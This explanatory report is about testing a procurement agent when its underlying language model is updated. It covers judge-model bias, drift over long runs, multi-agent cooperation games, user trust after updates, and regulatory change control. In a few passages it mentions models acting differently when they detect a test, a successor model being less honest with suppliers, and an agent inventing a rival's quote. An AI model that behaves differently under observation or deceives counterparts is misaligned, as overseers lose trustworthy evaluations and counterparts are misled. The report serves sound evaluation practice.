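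An operator can roughly check for this problem by running some episodes twice with each version, once as usual and once with a line saying that this is a test. If the line changes the new version's behavior much more than the old one's, the main comparison is suspect. If it changes neither version's behavior, that is reassuring but doesn't prove the comparison is sound, because a model that already treats the usual episodes as tests may behave the same with or without the line.

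### Errors of the judge model

A judge's constant bias cancels out when it scores both versions, but mislabeled replies can still distort the comparison. As Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, points out, a judge that is equally accurate on both versions changes the scale of the result. Suppose it correctly labels a share $q_1$ of cooperative replies and a share $q_0$ of refusals. Then

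$$\text{measured change} = (q_1 + q_0 - 1) \times \text{true change}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that is right on 90% of positive cases ($q_1 = 0.9$) and 70% of negative cases ($q_0 = 0.7$). Such a judge would shrink every change to 60% of its true size. A true fall of 8 points in sharing would appear as 4.8 and seem to be within the limit of 5. The tester can correct for this by having people label a sample of replies, using the labels to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$, and dividing the measured change by 0.6. This correction makes the confidence interval at least two thirds wider, so the test needs more episodes.

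Schultzberg adds that a judge with unequal accuracy can even reverse the direction of a change. Suppose the old version refuses bluntly, while the new one writes that it would be delighted to help as soon as stock allows. The judge correctly labels 90% of both versions' cooperative replies, but it mistakes 10% of the old version's refusals for cooperation and 40% of the new version's. True cooperation falls from 70% to 60%. The judge reports

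$$0.9 \times 70\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 66\%$$

for the old version and

$$0.9 \times 60\% + 0.4 \times 40\% = 70\%$$

for the new one, so a 10-point fall looks like a 4-point rise.

Judges respond to style, and some also favor models related to them. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares judges from different model families, two judges preferred their own family's output more than the other judges did, by 3.8% and 2.6%. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), bias related to reply length also differs between model families, so a correction that works for one provider's models may fail for another's. An operator changing providers should therefore use a judge related to neither the old model nor the new one.

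The tester should also have people label replies from both versions. In the example above, 100 refusals from each version would be plenty to expose the judge's mistake. For many decisions, the tester can avoid the problem by checking whether the parts or money actually moved, but stock records don't show whether the agent gave an honest reason for refusing.

Replacing the judge during a comparison is riskier still. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma was stricter on a set of specially selected proposals, but not clearly so on the rest. The new Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals an identical score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were not in the old version's top 30%. It still wrote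 a sensible, specific explanation for each score, so someone who read only the explanations would not have noticed the change.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change:

| Change in the judge | How it shows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All scores move up or down | The order of the replies stays the same | Convert the old scores to the new scale |
| It weighs qualities differently | Replies trade places | Rescore the old replies |
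| It stops telling replies apart | Nearly all scores are equal | Don't use the new judge |

They estimate that about 200 calls to the judge on a fixed set of items are enough to tell which kind has occurred. They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the rule also gave a diagnosis that fit two later pairs of judges. The items should come from the operator's own tests, because the new Mistral judge that failed on research proposals could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

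A provider can also update a judge without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes rescoring a fixed set of replies that people have already labeled. Since neither the replies nor the labels change, any shift in the scores must come from the judge. The set should include replies from both versions of the agent. If it contains only the old version's blunt refusals, rescoring can't show that the judge has started to score polite ones incorrectly.

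### Behavior that appears late

Most test episodes are short, but the procurement agent deals with the same suppliers for months. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models drifted away from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the standing instructions carry less weight as the rest of the text grows. If the new version drifts faster than the old one, the two can behave alike in a short test but quite differently later.

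*PASK* (2026) gives an example that concerns task quality. Its system, IntentFlow, scored 86.1 in the first four turns of a conversation, and GPT-5 Mini scored 86.7. By the sixtieth turn, IntentFlow's score had fallen by 5% and GPT-5 Mini's by 19%. A test that stopped after four turns would have rated them almost equal. *ContextEcho* (2026) follows 23 models through coding sessions, some of them thousands of steps long, and finds problems that short tests miss, such as replies that grow longer and stop following the required format. Compressing the history, as many harnesses do when it gets too long, did not undo these changes.

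Neither of these measured cooperation or fairness. The closest evidence on social behavior comes from *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), in which agents could commit to an immediate option at any point over 19 minutes. In 19,200 runs, the chance that an agent did so depended strongly on how much time had passed and was higher when agents could see what their peers were doing. However, Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns of ordinary chats did not forecast misconduct noticeably better than simulating one, though such chats usually involve no long relationship to damage.

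The tester can look for late changes by putting the same decision at several points in a long simulation. If both versions grant 60% of requests on day 2, but on day 60 the old version grants 58% and the new one 45%, the new version becomes less cooperative as the simulation goes on.

Memory can cause a similar change even when every conversation is short. After the update, the new version adds its own notes to the ones it inherited. Suppose a supplier makes one late delivery. The old version would have noted only that the delivery was late, but the new version writes that the supplier is unreliable. Months later it refuses to give that supplier credit, and the refusal looks reasonable to anyone who reads the note. A test that starts from a copy of the old memory would miss this change.

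The tester can instead let each version work through several simulated months and save the notes it keeps as memory. Each version then faces the same short episodes twice, once with its own notes and once with the other version's. If both versions refuse more credit when they read the new version's notes than when they read the old version's, the notes are the cause, and the operator may be able to fix the problem by changing the instructions for writing them. Hundreds of short episodes can start from one saved set of notes, but they all share its peculiarities, so five long runs per version provide only five independent sets for each version.

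## Effects on the people and agents around the updated agent

People and other agents adapt to how an agent behaves. Suppose the maintenance department keeps few spare bearings because the procurement agent has nearly always given it some of the production department's. If a new version shares less, maintenance may run out, and it may react by hoarding bearings and refusing production's requests. Giving both versions the same requests would measure the initial drop in sharing but not the reactions that follow, so the operator also has to test the new version with the agents and people it will deal with.

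### How a change spreads between two agents

Suppose two departments' agents swap scarce parts every week, and each reacts only to what the other did the week before. After its first move, an agent's behavior depends only on its reciprocation rate $p$ and its forgiveness rate $q$. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) calls this a reactive strategy. Tit-for-tat is the reactive strategy with $p = 1$ and $q = 0$.

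The difference $r = p - q$ measures how strongly an agent reacts to its counterpart. In the long run, the two cooperation rates $s_1$ and $s_2$ must satisfy $s_1 = q_1 + r_1 s_2$ and $s_2 = q_2 + r_2 s_1$, which gives

$$s_1 = \frac{q_1 + r_1 q_2}{1 - r_1 r_2}$$

*Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2010) credits this result to Nowak and Sigmund. The formula doesn't apply to two perfect tit-for-tat players, because its denominator is zero and their opening moves determine all their later ones.

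The table applies the formula to the rates Affonso measured for Claude Opus 4.6 (92.8% and 4.5%) and Gemini 3 Flash (83.6% and 0.3%). It also shows the average over a ten-round game in which both agents start by cooperating.

| Pair | First ten rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with Opus 4.6's rates | 76% each | 38% each |
| One with Opus's rates, one with Flash's | 65% and 61% | 18% and 15% |
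| Two agents with Flash's rates | 51% each | 2% each |

When the operator replaces one of the two Opus agents, the unchanged agent's long-run cooperation falls from 38% to 18%. Testing the agents separately would give little warning of this, because the two models differ by only 9 points against a counterpart that always cooperates.

Forgiveness makes most of the difference. For two identical agents, the formula simplifies to

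$$s = \frac{q}{q + (1 - p)}$$

where $1 - p$ is how often an agent defects on a cooperative counterpart, and $q$ is how often it gives a defector another chance. Opus breaks off cooperation 7.2% of the time and restores it 4.5% of the time. Flash breaks it off 16.4% of the time and almost never restores it.

Small changes grow in the same way. Suppose an update lowers both rates of one Opus agent by 2 points, well within a margin of 5. That agent's long-run cooperation then falls by 9 points and its counterpart's by 8. If both agents get the update, cooperation falls by 17 points for each. Agents that deal mainly with each other may therefore need much narrower margins on these two rates than agents that deal with people. The effect is larger when agents react strongly to each other, and de Melo and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to give more weight to a counterpart's strategy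 than non-reasoning models.

This is an idealized model, not a forecast. Real agents read the whole history, and people would probably step in before cooperation fell to 2%. The first ten rounds look very different from the long run because the effect of a friendly start fades slowly. For two Opus agents, the distance from the long-run rate halves about every five and a half rounds. Opus's forgiveness rate is also uncertain, because it faced only 179 defections in Affonso's games and forgave about eight. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 9%, which alone would put the long-run cooperation rate for two copies anywhere from 24% to 54%.

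### Groups in which only some agents are updated

In a larger group, replacing one agent can determine whether everyone succeeds. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and ten rounds to fill a shared pool. Each agent could add 0, 2 or 4 units per round. If the pool ended below 120 units, a simulated disaster could wipe out whatever the agents had kept.

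Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in all 60 games at low, moderate and high risk. Nearly every copy contributed exactly 2 units per round, just enough for the group to reach the target of 120. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six copies, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, and the others had left no margin for a missed contribution. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which contribute slightly more than they need to, coped with the same replacement.

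Conversely, groups made up entirely of Qwen almost never reached the target, but they usually did once Grok 4.20, which overpays, replaced one of the copies. A company could unknowingly depend on one generous agent in this way and find out only when it updates that agent. Generosity also led some of the other agents to pay less. For example, in a group with five copies of Grok, GPT-5.6 Luna paid 10.5 units, about half of an equal share.

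These models come from different companies, so they may differ more than two versions of one model. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested a pair closer to an update: GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o1. The models played a ten-round public goods game in groups of four, with every possible mix of the two. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95% of the time and o1 20%. Over the game, o1 lowered GPT-4o's cooperation more than GPT-4o raised o1's, and the group's overall rate ended below 50%.

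In the mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from contributions it didn't match. But all-o1 groups averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. An operator who ran both versions side by side and kept the higher earner would choose o1 and end up with the lowest-earning groups.

Huynh and colleagues prove that in their game, too, an agent that pays in less always expects to keep more than the others in its group, whether or not the group succeeds, because all six agents share one pool and one risk. They then simulated agents that tend to copy higher earners. In a population of six, at a 90% risk of disaster, this process favored models that reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that kept forming new groups, it favored Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. A comparison of versions in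 a single group should therefore use the group's total result.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found systematic differences in group cooperation even between model variants made from related checkpoints, which are saved states of a model in training. Group size also matters. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and larger groups ended up mostly selfish in all three of its games. With groups of four, competition between groups preserved some cooperation in two of the games. The behaviour of a pair of agents is therefore a poor guide to how a department of fifty will behave.

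### When a few agents keep the others cooperating

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, measured how much a group can depend on a few steady members. Ten agents played a public goods game for ten rounds. In each round, they chose what share of their wealth to put into a pot, which was tripled and split equally. Some groups included one or two programmed players that always gave everything. The other agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, and the results below exclude the programmed players.

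Without fixed cooperators, the agents typically began by giving about 55% of their wealth, and this share fell by about 3 percentage points per round. One fixed cooperator in ten almost stopped the decline. With two, contributions rose by about 1 point per round. Showing everyone's individual contributions, instead of only the group average, helped about as much as one fixed cooperator.

But the agents had not become more generous. Hu and colleagues asked them to predict what the others would give, and agents in groups with fixed cooperators gave less relative to their own predictions. After the tenth round, each agent played once more with nine "new strangers" and no fixed cooperators. Agents from the more cooperative groups gave no more than the rest, except for GPT-4.1 agents from groups with two fixed cooperators and public contributions. Each condition had only three runs, so the exact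 rates are uncertain.

The first few updates in a group may therefore have a disproportionately large effect. If one of ten agents was the steady contributor and stops being so after its update, the other nine may start to give less too. Conversely, when most agents still run the old version, a trial can make the new one look too good because the old agents keep it cooperating. Any staged release carries this risk, since the operator updates agents a few at a time. An operator could leave a few cooperative agents on the old version, but only until the provider retires it, and the other agents might take advantage of them in the meantime.

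### People who are used to the old version

Research on how people cope with updates began with simpler systems. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to the hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the remaining errors now concern elderly patients. She may then make worse decisions because she still trusts the program on those patients.

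In one experiment, paid online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI assistant recommended an answer, and the worker could accept it, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer for no reward. At first the assistant was right 80% of the time, so always accepting earned nothing on average. Workers made money only by learning where it failed, for example on blue squares.

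After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. When the update only removed errors, the teams earned more. When it also introduced errors on objects that the assistant used to get right, the teams earned less than those with no update, because the workers had to relearn when to trust the assistant.

Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They found that ordinary retraining can produce low scores. One model for predicting deaths in the hospital became more accurate overall when they trained it on more data, but it kept only 40% of the old version's correct answers.

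An operator can calculate a similar score for cooperation. In the earlier example of 400 paired requests, the old version cooperated on 280, and the new version cooperated on 232 of those, or 83%. The overall cooperation rate fell by only 5 points, but a department that had learned which requests the old version would grant would now be wrong about 17% of them. Two runs of the old version would also disagree on some requests, so the operator should compare the 17% with the result of a null test.

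The workers in this experiment noticed the change because they saw the result of every decision. An agent's colleagues often don't see every result, and they may trust it for too long. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. In the paper's own study, participants corrected the moves of a simple game-playing agent, then judged whether the updated agent was better, and they tended to assume it was. They judged more accurately after seeing the old and new versions side by side in the situation where the versions' scores differed most. They may have been optimistic partly because they had given the corrections themselves, which an office worker whose agent changes overnight has not done.

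People can lose trust in an agent that does nothing wrong. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites an argument that trust depends on what users expected as well as on the outcome. A supplier used to payment within two days may see payment after ten days as a bad sign, even if the contract allows thirty days.

The best-known reaction to a replaced model followed OpenAI's decision in August 2025 to make GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT instead of GPT-4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users called the successors "cold" and "robotic," and OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from the protest. Some users had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around its output, and 27% of the posts expressed personal attachment to it. In *The User Side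 of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), trust and the continuity of a relationship make up the largest group of reasons users gave for keeping GPT-4o, at 23% of the total.

These posts come from people who cared enough to protest, mostly about a chat assistant, so they don't show how common such feelings are among an agent's colleagues. They are also weak evidence about how the model changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports no known earlier study that measured whether the complaints were accurate. An operator should treat complaints after an update as a sign that people's expectations no longer fit the agent, then use the paired tests to find out whether the agent treats people differently.

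### Tests with real company

These findings suggest three additions to the tests of a single agent:

| Test | Compare with | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new versions in one group | The same group with only old versions | Old agents that cooperate less because of the new one |
| A group of only new versions | The same group with only old versions | Cooperation that depended on the old agents |
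| New version with counterparts used to the old one | New version with fresh counterparts | Harm from expectations that no longer fit |

For mixed groups, the tester should vary the number of updated agents. If six departments each run an agent, testing groups with zero, one, three, five and six new versions would show whether cooperation falls gradually or collapses at some point. *SODE* (2026) uses a similar design with five agents, where none, two or all five have instructions to be resilient cooperators, and reports results for cooperators and other players separately. An operator should also score old and new versions separately, because a test of the new version alone can't show a drop in the old versions' scores.

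Each version should take every position in the group equally often. Huynh and colleagues kept each model's positions together within a game, so they could not fully separate the effect of the mix of models from the effect of position. Each group counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. With 11 successes in 30 games, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 22% to 55%, so 30 groups are enough to detect a collapse but not a small decline.

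A group in which every agent uses the new version is worth testing even if the operator runs just one agent. Suppliers may use the same provider's model, and when the provider switches everyone to a new version, both sides of a negotiation change on the same day. Tests against copies of the same model are not enough, though, because they will tend to show cooperation at its highest. Most of the 16 cheaper models in Affonso's games cooperated with other models about as much as with themselves, or less.

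To test counterparts that are used to the old version, the tester can have it deal with simulated departments for several months and save the departments' memories. The tester then continues the simulation from that point twice, once with each version. Suppose these departments agree to 60% of swaps with the old version and 42% with the new, while departments with no history agree to 60% and 54%. The history then accounts for 12 points of the 18-point drop, and the tester should run the simulation long enough to see whether that part disappears as the departments adjust.

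It is harder to say how quickly people would adjust. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) had ten people and a language model play the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that changed strategy partway through. Their table gives a recovery time of 5.4 rounds for people and 3.7 for the model, but elsewhere the paper describes the model as slower, so neither figure is reliable enough for planning.

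An operator can measure this with its own staff by adapting Bansal and colleagues' design. Everyone works with the old version on simulated cases for a few weeks, then half switch to the new one. The tester records how often people accept the agent's proposals, how often they check them and how the cases turn out. Of those who switch, some should get no notice, some a short notice, and some a side-by-side view of the cases where the versions differ most. If only the last group notices that the new version has become too trusting of suppliers, the operator knows that an announcement alone won't protect the operator.

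## Change control in regulated industries

After the tests, someone has to decide whether to release the new version, and may have to explain that decision months later to a supplier who lost orders. Makers of medicines and medical devices have long made similar decisions, because a careless change to a device or production line can injure patients. They first validate a system by collecting documented evidence that it does its job reliably. After that, they change it only through change control, the formal procedure for proposing, assessing, approving and recording a change.

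Most operators have no legal duty to treat a model update this way. But regulated companies have had to settle questions that any operator faces, such as who may approve a change and what to do when a supplier won't reveal how its product works. US bank regulators replaced their rules in 2026, European drug regulators are still drafting theirs, and both have had trouble fitting language models into their rules.

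### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing a medical device, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This process works for a hip implant but is slow for a program that reads scans and could improve with every new batch of images. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the agency authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without another submission.

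According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is the current guidance, a plan should have three parts:

- **Planned modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Protocol:** how it will develop, test and release each change.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

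For a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, the plan might describe retraining it to read images from a new make of scanner. The protocol might require the retrained program to find at least 92% of strokes in a set of scans not used for training. The impact assessment would list the risk that the program gets worse on images from the old scanners, so the protocol would also require testing on those images. The manufacturer can release the retrained version to hospitals if it passes, and otherwise keeps the old one in use.

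The plan doesn't cover a change in what the device is for (such as looking for tumors as well as strokes), changes the plan doesn't describe, or versions the manufacturer tested in some other way. A manufacturer that wants to rewrite the plan itself usually has to go back to the FDA. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the December 2024 guidance kept nearly the same list of eligible changes as the earlier draft, so these limits are not new.

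An operator of an office agent could write a similar plan, but the list of modifications would be almost empty. Unlike the stroke program's manufacturer, which does its own training and knows what it will change, an operator that rents a model knows only that a new version will come. It can still write the more valuable parts of the plan, the protocol and the impact assessment, in advance. The people in charge then debate tests and limits once and can reuse them for every routine update.

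### Banks and the models they buy

Banks use statistical models to price loans, estimate losses and detect fraud. From 2011, the main US guidance for banks on the risks of these models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

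The new guidance is looser. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than \$30 billion in assets, and they will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. They also excluded generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to rely on their own risk management for such systems. A bank that runs a negotiating agent on a language model therefore can't treat SR 26-2 as the rule for its updates, although some of its principles would still help any operator.

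The most useful concept is effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get something changed. Standing is easy to overlook. A reviewer who finds that the new version pays dishonest suppliers, but can only add a comment to a file, is not providing effective challenge. The agencies no longer put much weight on where the reviewer sits in the organization. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes the new approach as more proportional and less prescriptive. A small company could ask someone in finance to review the procurement agent's tests.

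The guidance also covers models that a bank buys from a vendor. The agencies accept that the vendor may not share its code or data, but still advise the bank to validate the product, monitor it and compare its outputs with later outcomes. The procurement agent's operator could make this comparison by checking how many of the suppliers that the agent paid in advance went on to deliver. This partly addresses the oracle problem, but it can't show whether the agent was right to turn a supplier down, because nobody learns whether that supplier would have delivered.

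When a bank urgently needs a model before validation is finished, the agencies suggest that it tell the people affected about the model's limitations, restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. An operator could do the same when a provider retires the old version before the tests are complete.

The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the agencies would soon ask for comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The request was still planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). On November 4 the OCC went ahead with a framework for its own examiners. The framework is about "super intelligence", a recent executive order's term for AI.

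Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements. It suggests that a bank document an agent's purpose and limits before deployment and again after a material change. Banks may also adapt their validation to systems that behave unpredictably or run on models that a third party keeps updating, as most agents do. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

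The OCC (2026) also suggests ranking risk by the consequences of a failure, how much power the agent has and how closely people oversee it. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text for staff. The procurement agent's power to pay suppliers in advance is a better guide to how much testing an update needs than the size of the change in the model.

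### Drug manufacturing

Drug companies must follow good manufacturing practice, which is a set of rules meant to ensure that every batch of a medicine is the same and safe. Under the European Union's guide, a company that wants to replace a mixing machine first assesses how the new machine could affect the product, and the responsible staff authorize the change. The company then reviews supporting data, such as tests on trial batches, before final approval. Later it checks whether the change worked as intended. This last step is easy to leave out for a model update because the project seems finished once the new version is running.

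The guide already has an annex on computer systems, which allows changes only under a defined procedure. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on a new Annex 22 about AI. The draft would have required a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces, the same idea as testing a new version against the old one's baseline. A company would have had to justify any decision not to retest after a change. Scilife, which sells quality software to life-science companies, also points to requirements for independent test data and for separate results on subgroups. Subgroup results can reveal changes that don't show up in an average.

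However, the draft said that companies should not use generative AI or language models in critical applications, because their behavior is probabilistic. Many commenters objected, and GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that they preferred rules based on risk to a ban on particular technologies. The European Medicines Agency is now reconsidering the ban, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, and held a workshop on it on June 30 and July 1, 2026. The annex had still not been adopted in August, when IntuitionLabs (2026) reviewed its status. In November, an international body of drug inspectors backed a new group of experts on AI. Until the annex takes effect, companies have to apply the older rules, which do not mention any particular technology.

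A validated mixer should give nearly the same result every time, so one bad batch is a reason to stop and investigate. A probabilistic model can respond differently to the same request, so one refused request for stock doesn't justify stopping the agent. An operator that borrows change control for an agent therefore has to replace the fixed specification with a range of acceptable rates for behaviours such as refusal.

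### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Before such a system goes on the market, the company responsible for it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against those requirements. The system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

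Under the Act's definition, a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act explicitly excludes changes that were determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This approach is similar to the FDA's plan.

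Suppose a company built a hiring agent on another company's model and assessed only that version. If an updated model ranks older applicants lower, the update may well meet the definition of a substantial modification, because it could put the agent in breach of the requirements on bias. The company would have a better case that it did not if the original assessment had described how new versions would be tested and approved. But it is hard to say whether a regulator would accept "the next version from our provider" as a planned change, since nobody could have known what the new model would be like. The explicit exemption also fits poorly, because replacing an agent's model does not involve the agent learning anything.

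These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments that took effect on July 27 postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*). Most systems already in use by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so a model update could bring an older hiring agent under the rules.

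The procurement agent is probably not a high-risk system, because it deals with companies. That could change if some suppliers are self-employed people and the agent judges whether they are creditworthy enough to be paid in advance.

### A change record for the procurement agent

An operator that isn't bound by any of these rules can still combine the useful parts. It could start by sorting updates into classes, so that a routine update doesn't need the same amount of work as a change of provider:

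| Class | Example | Tests | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Next version from the same provider, with the same instructions, tools and memory | Standing tests and limits | Head of purchasing |
| Unplanned | A different provider, or new fine-tuning | Standing tests, long simulations and tests in groups | Head of purchasing, after consulting the departments that request stock |
| New job | The agent may now sign yearly contracts | New tests, limits and baseline | As for a new agent |
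| Forced | The provider changes the model without notice | Standing tests, as soon as possible | Temporary limits, such as a person approving every advance payment |

The record for a planned update might look like this. The operator fills in everything except the evidence before running the new version. The figures are illustrative, and the limits are those set earlier for this agent.

| Entry | Content |
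|---|---|
| Change | The provider's next version replaces the current one, both pinned; the reasoning setting stays the same |
| Reason | The provider will retire the current version in 61 days |
| Class | Planned |
| Main risks | Money lost on advance payments, departments left without parts, suppliers losing orders for no good reason |
| Tests | 850 cases for each of the four measures, with both versions, plus a null test |
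| Limits | Sharing from 55% to 70%; sound credit at least 75%; unsound credit at most 10%; order gap at most 5 points |
| Decision | Release if all four pass; reject if sharing or sound credit fails; otherwise the approver decides and writes down why |
| Reviewer | A financial analyst who did not work on the agent and can stop the release |
| Approver | Head of purchasing |
| Evidence kept | Cases, replies, results, and the versions of the model, harness and judge |
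| Way back | The old version until its retirement; after that, staff take over credit and stock decisions |
| Later check | After three months, compare advance payments with deliveries |

The number of cases needed depends on the chance that an acceptable version passes all four tests. With about 500 cases for each measure, every test would have roughly 80% power, so an acceptable version would pass all four only about 41% of the time ($0.8^4$) if the tests were independent. With 850 cases for each measure, it would pass all four about 80% of the time.

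Under the decision entry, an update must be rejected if it makes the agent worse, but the head of purchasing may accept one that only fails to fix an old fault or has an inconclusive test result.

Besides checking the final figures, the reviewer should compare the cases in the record with those in the results and read some of the replies. If the team dropped 60 cases in which the new version gave no clear answer, without reporting it, the results could look fine and still be wrong.

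### What carries over

The practice of setting limits before seeing results applies to AI agents almost unchanged. In the FDA's system, the manufacturer commits to its tests before the changed device exists, so it can't adjust them to suit the outcome. An operator has at least as much reason to do this, because people disagree about the right level of cooperation and can argue for almost any result. Singh's review of published claims about compressed models showed that the practice is also rare.

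Independent review also applies to agent updates, although the reviewer should be independent of the provider as well as of the team that built the agent. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) advises buyers to keep control of both the test cases and the method of judging the results. Zava illustrates the danger with OpenAI's evaluation tools, which were scheduled to shut down on November 30, the same day that Anthropic was due to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that used that model and had built its tests on those tools would have had to move the tests in the middle of an update.

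Records may matter even more for an agent than for a machine. Drug companies keep samples from every batch so that they can test them again if a patient falls ill. An operator can't keep a sample of a rented model after it is retired, so the stored replies are the only remaining evidence of how it behaved. Suppose a supplier complains in June that its orders have almost stopped since January. The operator can use the record to see which version divided the orders, what its order gap was in the tests and who accepted it. Without the record, the operator can only test the current version and guess how the version in use at the time behaved.

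### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug company can lock a validated machine and use it for ten years, but an operator can't do the same with a rented model. The model also runs on machines that the operator can't see, as Soto Valero (2026) points out in *Your Model Is a Dependency*. Being unable to look inside the model is a smaller obstacle, because the tests in the change record need only the agent's decisions, and banks have long had to judge vendors' products by their results.

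A contract can give the operator some of the missing control. In October 2026 a new clause for AI purchases by the US government took effect, numbered GSAR 552.239-7001. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, issued it as a deviation from the usual rules ahead of formal rulemaking, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Zava summarizes the terms that matter for updates:

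- Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the buyer access to the old and new versions at the same time, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- The contractor must report a material change that makes performance or truthfulness worse, or weakens the model's guardrails, within seven days of identifying it.
- The government may run its own automated tests on the system as configured for its users.

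These terms are weaker than they first appear. The contractor promises only "reasonable efforts", and the seven days start when it identifies the change, which may be long after the change began. If another company controls the model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor. PilieroMazza, a law firm, called the overlap periods in the June draft far less burdensome than those in the previous version. Private buyers with less bargaining power than the government may get even weaker terms.

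Thirty days is also short. Marshall reported that replacing a model usually takes weeks of extra engineering. If an operator spends three weeks making the new version work at all, it has nine days left to run the social tests, have someone review them and decide. With the 15-day window for a minor version, it would have none. The standing tests therefore have to be ready before the notice arrives, and the operator should run them as soon as the new version is available, even if it is still fixing other problems. It can repeat them once the harness is final.

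Frequent updates are a problem in themselves. A three-month validation may be reasonable for a machine that will run for ten years, but not for a model that will be replaced in six months. Computing is the smaller part of the burden. Testing two versions on 850 cases for each of four measures produces 6,800 decisions, and software can score most of them. People still have to review the results and consult other departments, and if they do this every few months, they may start to approve updates without reading the results. The planned class helps by limiting what they must review, but it works only if the reviewer sometimes stops a release.

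A more basic difference is that engineers usually know which parts of a machine a change can affect. If a drug company replaces its mixer, it doesn't have to retest the machine that prints the labels. A new model affects everything the agent does, so the operator can't safely assume that any of its behavior is unchanged. For example, an impact assessment for switching from GPT-6 Astra to the cheaper GPT-6 Sol would probably have focused on costs and given no reason to test honesty, yet Sol was less honest with suppliers than Astra in Andon Labs' simulations.

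These regimes protect patients, borrowers, the quality of medicines and the soundness of banks. None of the rules described here mentions validating cooperation or trust toward a counterpart. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a department that goes without a spare part would matter only if the bank lost money. The federal purchasing clause comes a little closer because it mentions truthfulness. According to PubKGroup, the June draft also required political neutrality and let the government evaluate it. But truthfulness and neutrality here concern what the model tells its user, so a procurement agent could meet both requirements and still invent a rival's quote when it bargains with a supplier.

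A company could therefore follow one of these procedures perfectly and never notice that its agent had become less cooperative. The procedure ensures that the company runs the tests it chose and acts on the results, but doesn't help it choose what to test.

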